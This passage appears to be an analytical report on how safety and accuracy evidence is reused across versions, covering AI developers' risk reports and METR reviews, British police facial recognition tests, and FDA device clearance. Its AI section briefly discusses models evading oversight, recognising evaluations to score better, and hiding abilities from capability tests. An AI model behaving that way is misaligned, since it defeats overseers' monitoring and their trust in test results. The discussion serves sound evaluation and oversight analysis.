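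For misalignment, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophe is low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a coverage date of 15 July, almost ten weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. Its misalignment section concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. Of the section's roughly 65 pages, about one covers other models and about one more is headed "Looking forward".

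Whether the August conclusion extends to Opus 5.5 depends on which part of the argument one looks at. Anthropic built it from several claims:

- *Covert capabilities.* Current models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Most of the rest depends on this, because a lack of observed sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would probably have noticed it.
- *Experience with earlier models.* Severe misalignment across many situations did not turn up in earlier Claude models, and Anthropic trained the newer ones in similar ways.
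- *Monitoring and other controls.* Anthropic would probably catch and stop most harmful behaviour inside the company, through measures like automated monitoring, code review and restricted environments.

The controls are part of Anthropic's systems, so evidence about them can carry over to a new model as long as the controls stay the same and the model is no better at evading them. Experience with earlier models carries over if the training is still similar, and the record grows with every model. Covert capability can rise with general ability, so it has to be measured again for each new model.

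Anthropic collected new evidence about how Opus 5.5 behaves. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions were timely because, when Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at AISI. Anyone who cites an old report has to account for what has happened since, and testing the new model on similar incidents is a sensible way to do so.

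A better audit score is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that was better at recognising tests could score higher without behaving any better elsewhere. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

The new tests also found changes for the worse. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, which a comparison of overall ability would not have revealed.

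So the citation of the August report was defensible, and Anthropic had more support than the citation alone. The card's summary compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which all came out after the coverage date, but it doesn't directly compare Opus 5.5 with the models the report was about. Outsiders can't make the missing comparison themselves, because Anthropic never released Model 2.

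Spelling out that link would also help show whether approvals that cited a rating need rechecking when it changes. In July, Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low" and used this in its argument for Opus 5. In August, it rated the risk "low" in an assessment covering Mythos 5 and Model 2. Both ratings could be right, because Fable 5 has more safeguards than Mythos 5, and because Model 2 may have raised the overall rating. But if Anthropic had become more worried about the underlying model, the July argument for Opus 5 would also need another look.

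### What METR's later reviews covered

Outside review could help readers decide how far a Risk Report's conclusions extend, but Anthropic's policy rarely requires it. The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated research) and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as "a very high bar". Anthropic has sought reviews anyway, and METR wrote two of the August report.

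In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of the report that Opus 5.5's card relies on. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had not commented publicly on the report when Opus 5.5 was released, and the review appeared four weeks later, on 20 October.

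METR had much better access for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

That second finding affects later models more than the July ones. An early warning threshold serves the same purpose as Google's alert thresholds, so a model that has crossed it no longer provides a margin for the next few models. Opus 5.5 was at least as capable as Mythos 5.1 in this area, and Anthropic had presented Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model yet. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Opus 5.5 almost certainly had too. It could still be safe to deploy, but Anthropic would need to justify that with evidence about Opus 5.5 itself and with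 its safeguards.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion report, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors, which is a fair concern in a report about accelerating AI research. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have little basis for applying them to another model. They would need to know which facts the conclusions depended on, and Anthropic removed most of those facts.

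The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and the August report has sections on updated thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Anthropic described the April revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. Readers still need to check that a threshold stayed the same before judging whether Claude got closer to it between February and August.

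Regular reports have the benefit of leaving room for detail and candour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of them at first but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A company that had to produce a 186-page report for every release would probably write something shorter and less candid.

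### How OpenAI decides what needs a report

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks at that threshold. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI uses them. It also includes major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, and incremental updates that are unexpectedly capable.

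On paper, OpenAI's rule is broad because it covers configuration changes, which many policies neglect, as well as new weights. But OpenAI, like Google, has to judge a model's abilities before deciding whether to test them. The rule also exempts risks that existing safeguards already address, so as OpenAI's models become more dangerous and its safeguards grow, the question for each new model shifts from what it can do to whether the old safeguards still work on it.

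GPT-4.1 came out the same week as that version of the framework, and OpenAI released it without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did run standard safety evaluations, and a month later it published results on a web page. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued then that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, a stronger model that had its own system card. This is again the argument from a more capable reference model, and it was probably right about dangerous abilities. But OpenAI published the o3 card two days after it released GPT-4.1, so customers had no report on either model at release.

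In December 2025, OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The card describes OpenAI's approach to safety mitigations as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but reports new test results for both the quick version of GPT-5.2 and the slower, more deliberate one. This division is sensible. A description of how OpenAI bans abusive accounts can stay accurate when the model changes. But a model's training to refuse is part of its weights, and a filter tuned to one model's answers may do worse on another's, so these safeguards need new tests. Because the approach is only "largely" the same, readers also have to compare three documents to find out what is different.

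OpenAI published a separate report for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and put the model through its full set of pre-release safety evaluations. It has continued to publish shorter documents, such as those for the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-Rosalind-6, a specialised model. An addendum suits a routine update better than it suits a specialised model, because specialising is meant to make a model better in one field than its general-purpose parent. If that field is dangerous, the parent's safety results there are the ones least likely to hold for the new model.

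### Pro modes

OpenAI sells some models in a Pro version, which uses the same model but runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, using more computation on each question. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Pro together, as it had done with GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it had not repeated its safety evaluations in the Pro setting because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong proxy.

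Applying the ordinary version's results to OpenAI's Pro version seems fine for some kinds of behaviour. If a model reliably refuses to write abusive messages, running it several times in parallel is unlikely to change that. For dangerous abilities, the inference should run from the stronger mode to the weaker one. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly in its high-effort mode and applied the results to the weaker one, but OpenAI did the reverse. The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a company can't know in advance how much the extra computation will matter. It could find out without repeating every test by running the Pro version on the few where the ordinary version came closest to a threshold.

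### METR's conclusions about models it had not tested

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, spreading on its own or sabotaging its developer. It argued that the same would be true of models developed somewhat further than the one it tested.

METR mainly measured GPT-5's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, far below the level at which it would start to worry. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about how the company had trained the model, because a time horizon is weak evidence of what a model can do if the model hides its abilities.

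In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. It also made its forecast more explicit, judging that OpenAI's models were unlikely to become dangerous through automated research or independent replication over the following six months, provided that progress did not depart sharply from the trend. This forecast is better than an open-ended assurance because it has an end date and a condition that people can check.

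The margin such a forecast needs depends on how fast time horizons grow. METR had found that they doubled about every seven months over the long run, and about every four months more recently. In six months, a time horizon of 2.7 hours would grow to about 4.9 hours at the slower rate and about 7.6 hours at the faster one. Both are well below the level that would concern METR.

Then METR estimated a time horizon of more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, less than three months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This shows how fast a margin can shrink, though it doesn't show that METR was wrong, because the uncertainty was very large and the forecast was about OpenAI's models. By July 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. Although this involved a different company and a different kind of threshold, a conclusion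 that looked comfortable in August 2025 would have been a poor guide to the models of a year later.

METR tied a more recent assessment to dates instead of to a model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Nobody has to decide whether a minor update counts as a new model, because the assessment covers whatever the companies were running in those four weeks, but its conclusions don't extend past 16 March.

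The results soon became part of the evidence for a later model anyway. When METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it drew on that report for background about trends and earlier models. It also used scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR's summary explains all this, so readers can see how much of the assessment came from testing Mythos 5.1.

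## British police and accuracy tests cited for other facial recognition software and settings

British police forces have reused tests of facial recognition much as AI companies reuse safety tests, except that the tested and deployed systems sometimes came from different manufacturers. The police cases are easier to check because a few numbers define much of the range of conditions in which a test result is valid.

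### How a match threshold works

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with each photograph on a list and gives every pair a similarity score. The match threshold is the lowest score at which the software reports a possible match. If police lower the threshold, the software finds more of the people they are looking for but also picks out more strangers who look like them. Raising it has the opposite effect.

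A missed match may let a dangerous person walk past, while a false match can lead officers to stop an innocent one. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

Error rates can differ between ethnic groups at one threshold and not at another. Suppose people who aren't on the watchlist never score above 0.55 against anyone on it if they belong to one group, but a few from another group score up to 0.59. At a threshold of 0.6, neither group gets any false matches. If the threshold is lowered to 0.57, the second group gets some, even though the software hasn't changed.

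A longer list also produces more false matches, because each extra photograph is another chance of one. When false matches are rare, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many.

### The 2023 test of the London and South Wales system

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality when it trialled live facial recognition. The force had not checked, either itself or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept the details confidential, but the court held that a force can't delegate this duty. The ruling seems to let a force rely on someone else's test if the test is independent and covers the software the force uses.

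South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the system they both used. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested version 4 of NEC's NeoFace. In the summer of 2022, 405 recruits, mainly acting extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Mansfield then ran the recorded video through the software against a list of the recruits' photographs and about 178,000 custody photographs. The list was far longer than any the police used, which made rare errors easier to see, and Mansfield scaled the results to more typical lists of 10,000 and 1,000 photographs.

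At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised people on the list 89% of the time. With 10,000 photographs on the list, it would falsely match about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on it, and with 1,000 photographs about one in 60,000. These figures also depended on other settings. Mansfield first used stricter rules for which faces the software tried to match, and the recognition rate was then only 85%. Under those rules, raising the threshold to 0.64 removed all false matches but cut the recognition rate to 79%, while lowering it to 0.56 increased the rate to 94% and produced more than four times as many false matches as 0.6.

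At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 of the recruits, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although Black recruits made 29% of the walks. At 0.6 it falsely matched seven, of whom four were Asian, three Black and none White. Mansfield found that this smaller imbalance was not statistically significant, so the system counted as "equitable" at 0.6 and above. That convention is reasonable, but a test based on seven people can detect only a very large difference. The stronger evidence for using 0.6 is that false matches were rare in every group.

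Accuracy also depended on the software version. Earlier versions of NeoFace had recognised about 72% of people and falsely matched about one in 1,000, on lists of 2,000 to 4,000. The newer version was much better, but nobody could have known that without testing it.

The two forces reaffirmed their use of the technology when the results came out. According to Computer Weekly, they cited the finding that there were no statistically significant differences at certain settings. MCTD, a technology research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the test and stated the "0.6 or above" condition in full.

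The forces were less careful about retrospective searches, in which police look for a suspect's image in a database after a crime. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reported "no demographic performance variation" for this use. Mansfield had also called the retrospective results equitable, but only in terms of finding the right person, which the software did in every one of about 4,000 searches. Those searches used no threshold, so the software would always have returned somebody, even if the right person was missing. Mansfield found that most scores of 0.56 and above between different people involved Black recruits.

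By December 2025, at least one prominent endorsement no longer mentioned the condition. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* quotes a Home Office announcement in which Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", while calling for legal safeguards and oversight. He may have been referring to the 2023 test, which covered one product at certain thresholds, but British forces had bought live software from at least two companies.

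### The Police National Database

The Home Office published a less reassuring test that month. British police make about 25,000 searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software used for these searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory reused the recruits' photographs from 2022 and a database of about 180,000 images. The table gives the share of people the software found when they were in the database, followed by the share of searches that returned somebody when the right person was not in it.

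| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

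At 0.8, false matches were also much more common for Asian people (4.0%) than for White people (0.04%). Even at the higher threshold of 0.9, the software found 98% of Asian people but only 87% of Black people. The laboratory also noted that whose images police choose to submit can affect the mix of people returned more than the software's bias does.

In its *Summary* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, but did not say what that setting was. If the 99% came from this test, the table suggests police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.8, false matches were roughly a hundred times as common for Black women as for White women. At 0.7, they were only about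 five times as common, but most searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. The "limited set of circumstances" therefore probably included ordinary searches at the setting police normally used.

The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test. If false matches rose in proportion, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about one search in five. This estimate is rough, because the proportional rule breaks down at high rates and police may search only part of the database. But the percentages in the table are probably too low for a national search.

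Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. The chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

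Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who speaks for the council on the database, told DESIblitz that the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Whether it did depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. In NPL's test, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the correct matches, so if police images were as clear as the laboratory's, most of the lost matches were probably wrong. But police often search with images from CCTV and doorbells, and with those a high threshold may discard many correct matches too. Forces could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches against cases they had already solved.

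The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

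Cognitec said that later versions were more accurate and much less biased. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version was 5.9. Cognitec's claim may be a good reason to upgrade, but it does not make version 5.5 any safer, and NPL was right to test the version that police were using.

### Essex Police and a borrowed threshold

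Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from another company, Corsight. In 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality assessment through a freedom of information request. In it, Essex wrote that it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" so that false matches would be equally rare across groups. That figure came from NPL's test of NeoFace, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

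A threshold can't be carried over like this because each manufacturer has its own scoring scale. The National Physical Laboratory warned in its report on the police database that thresholds for different algorithms are "not directly comparable". With the same recruits and lists of about 180,000 photographs, NeoFace produced false matches 0.3% of the time at 0.6, while Cognitec's software produced them 32.6% of the time at 0.7, which seems stricter.

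Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that the force claimed in the assessment to have "carefully considered issues regarding bias and algorithmic injustice". Big Brother Watch disputes this in *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025), and critics told Computer Weekly that the force had relied only on tests of other forces' software.

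"Exclusively" may be too strong. In its newer assessment, Essex Police (2026) lists results for Corsight's software from two American government bodies. The supplier had provided these results during procurement, so Essex had some evidence about the right company's software before buying it. But the results dated from July 2022, and the supplier had chosen what to provide.

Essex Police also reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts on the street, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. This is good evidence that false alerts were rare at the settings Essex used. However, one false alert is too few to show whether the rate differs between groups, and the figure doesn't include people the cameras missed.

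Researchers at Cambridge then ran a controlled test of the Essex system and found signs of bias. Essex stopped using its cameras before the ICO audited it that November. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) made the pause public in March 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026) said its warnings had proved right, but only after the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, a force spokesperson told Liberty Investigates that the force had worked with the supplier to review the results and "seek to update the software", commissioned more academic work and revised its procedures. Pausing was the right response, but Essex could have commissioned such a test before it first used the cameras.

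That month the force could finally cite a National Physical Laboratory test of its own supplier's software. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) again used the 2022 recruits and video. Apollo 4 may not be the version the Cambridge researchers tested, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Corsight's thresholds are whole numbers. At 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised 89% of people, and with a list of 18,000 photographs it would falsely match about one passer-by in 5,700. The laboratory considered the software equitable at 55 and above. If the 0.6 in the Essex assessment meant 60 on this scale, the borrowed threshold happened to be safe, but Essex could not have known that from a test of NeoFace.

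At a threshold of 50, false matches were significantly more common for some groups than for others. For Black women, the expected false match rate was about one in 375 with a list of 18,000 photographs and one in 3,700 with a list of 1,800. Police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000, so the same software at the same threshold exceeded the limit only with the longer list.

The pass at 55 was also less secure than it looks, because it was based on only seven false alerts involving three people, none of them White. The false alert rate for Black women depended on a single recruit. With a list of 18,000 photographs, it works out at about one in 1,200, barely within the limit, and if taken at face value, it would exceed the limit with a list of 22,000. One person is far too few for a reliable estimate, but a force with a longer list should not assume that the result applies to it.

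Other forces have begun to rely on evidence from Essex. Kent Police (2026) lists the same two American results from the supplier, and an assessment by an outside professor that it marks "Completed for Essex". The argument is that the same product will work equally well in a new place, which is much better than relying on a test of different software. It still requires Kent to use the same version, threshold and length of list. Kent was also waiting for NPL's results. POST, Parliament's science office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition by March 2026, so sharing evidence in this way could avoid a lot of duplicated work.

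### Limits that the citations left out

Mansfield acknowledged limits of the 2023 test. The photographs were mostly clear, because the photographers usually retook blurred ones. They were also taken within a day or two of the images they were compared with, so the test could not show how well the software works with old custody photographs. The analysis by ethnic group left out people of mixed or other ethnicity. In all three tests, NPL excluded the staff who check possible matches.

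Some citations included the threshold condition and others left it out, even within the Home Office. The department wrote in its *Summary* that the replacement software for the national database "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A week later, a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new software "has no statistically significant bias".

The *Summary* omitted the limits on image quality and database size. The Home Office also gave the title of the 2023 NeoFace report as the source of the full Cognitec results. This was probably a mistake, but a reader who looked up that title would have found a more favourable report on different software.

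The missing evidence about staff matters most because the Home Office and police chiefs responded to the findings of bias mainly by pointing to human checks. They said trained staff review every possible match, and they reissued the training. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches. Some users also submitted blurred images or images with several faces, which NPL's tests had largely avoided. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

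Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework". That is unfair to NPL, which ran the tests independently, but the forces and the Home Office wrote their own summaries of the results. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body could start by requiring any force that cites a test to publish its own system's version, threshold and list length beside those of the tested system.

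## Medical AI, cleared by comparison with earlier devices and under plans for later changes

Most medical AI reaches the American market by comparison with an earlier device, which can be another company's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

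### How the FDA compares a new device with an old one

Most AI devices belong to the FDA's moderate-risk class. The manufacturer of such a device usually files a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the law, in which it identifies an earlier device called the predicate. The FDA clears the new device if it finds it "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), that depends on the answers to four questions:

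1. Do both devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If it does, the devices are not equivalent.
4. If it does not, do the manufacturer's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market? The FDA can demand clinical data here.

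Suppose a company sells software that moves brain scans with signs of a stroke to the top of a radiologist's queue. A rival's product does the same job with a different neural network, so the FDA's decision on it would probably depend on its test data. If the rival wanted its software to diagnose strokes without a radiologist, the comparison would fail at the first step because the intended use would be different.

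This repeats the argument from a reference model, with the advantage that the FDA compares uses as well as abilities. But the predicate has to meet few requirements. The regulation excludes a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. Unlike the European method for reference systems, it does not require the predicate to qualify for approval today.

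Clearance is also a judgement relative to an earlier device. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance doesn't establish clinical benefit, or even that two devices on sale today would give comparable results. A manufacturer with a new kind of device that has no predicate can use a separate route called De Novo. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence.

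### How the comparisons form chains

Once the FDA has cleared a device, another manufacturer can use it as the predicate for a newer one, which can then serve as the predicate for the next. Each device is compared only with the one before it. Suppose each new device's tumour detection rate is 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, a difference too small for the manufacturers' studies to pick up. After five more clearances, the newest device's rate would be 10 points lower than the first's, although no single comparison had shown a decline.

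In 2023 Muehlematter and colleagues traced the chains of predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) behind AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a similar pattern among the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024. All but nine went through the 510(k) route. Their manufacturers cited 141 different main predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Half of the predicates had been on the market for less than 2.2 years, so a chain could gain four or five links in a decade.

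Comparing a new device with a predicate that has no AI reveals little about how trained software fails, such as by doing badly on patients unlike those in its training data. The argument for the new device then depends almost entirely on its own test data, and outsiders often can't see enough of that data to judge it. Only 29% of the public summaries that Almarie and colleagues read gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, found that only 18% of the summaries listed where the studies took place.

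Chains of predicates also make it hard to follow up a fault. The FDA checks the predicate's status when it reviews the new device, but nothing in these criteria triggers a new review of a device if its predicate fails later. Almarie and colleagues warn that the mixed ancestry may make it harder to monitor safety problems across related products.

### Which changes need a new submission

Clearance applies to a device as the FDA reviewed it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains when a manufacturer must submit a changed device for another review. A device with a 510(k) needs a new one for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader, covering any change that affects safety or effectiveness,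 with some exceptions. For smaller changes, the manufacturer usually only has to keep a record.

The word "could" makes this a fairly strict version of the substantial modification rule, because a manufacturer can't avoid a submission just by expecting the change to be an improvement. Even retraining a model to make it more accurate can require one. But the manufacturer first judges whether a change needs a submission, and the FDA may never hear about a change the manufacturer considers minor.

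The rule suits a device that changes every few years. In 2024 the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days, according to Almarie and colleagues. A company that wanted to retrain its model every three months would therefore finish each new version before the FDA had cleared the previous one.

### Getting future changes authorised in advance

In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers a way around this problem. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another submission. The current edition of the FDA's guidance (2025), published in August 2025, recommends that a plan have the same three parts as in the December 2024 edition:

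- *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether they will be the same in every hospital.
- *Modification protocol.* The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
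- *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms, so it follows the protocol to collect new data, retrain the model and test it. The new version passes only if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer then updates the labelling, tells users and records the change.

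Comparing each version with the original device prevents the gradual decline that can happen along a chain of predicates. Congress similarly requires another company that cites a device with a plan as a predicate to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

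The examples also show where a plan ends.

| Hypothetical device | Change within its plan | Change outside its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms after retraining | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones with good enough cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
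| Feeding-tube checker for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

Every change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally also within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA considers most changes to those conditions or patients too hard to assess in advance. The software for detecting collapsed lungs falls outside the plan even though, in the example, it is as accurate as the feeding-tube checker and uses the same images.

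A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule, so the manufacturer files a new submission if the change is significant. It will probably also have to file one if it makes a planned change but can't follow the protocol, as with the ventilator adviser. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

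The main weakness of these plans is that the FDA approves the test but doesn't see the result before each release. The manufacturer keeps the evidence in its own records. The FDA wants a summary of the changes in the manufacturer's next submission but does not intend to review them again. The quality of the test therefore matters a lot. A manufacturer that used the same test patients for every update could gradually select versions that happened to suit those patients, so the FDA asks how manufacturers will keep their test data separate.

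Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) seems to describe a real plan for later changes, from August 2026, for GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software, which outlines structures on scans for planning cancer treatment. The headline is misleading about what such plans permit, because devices that go through the 510(k) route are cleared, not approved, and many plans cover updates that engineers make by hand.

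Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 (17%) of the 168 devices from 2024. They suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to use the plans. That is plausible, but nearly all of these manufacturers had filed before the FDA published its final guidance on 4 December that year. Plans may become more common elsewhere too. The EU AI Act allows for changes planned in advance, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

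### One sepsis model in different hospitals

A plan covers changes to the software, but a device's performance can also vary between hospitals. The best-documented case is a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The hospitals relied on Epic's own figures rather than an FDA clearance.

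Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

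People often cite this result as proof that a model can fail when it moves to a new hospital, but Epic and Singh's team had also measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and timed its onset by when doctors began to act. Singh's team used a definition closer to the public health authorities' and ignored scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Part of the model's apparent accuracy came from predicting what doctors already knew, which wasn't useful to them.

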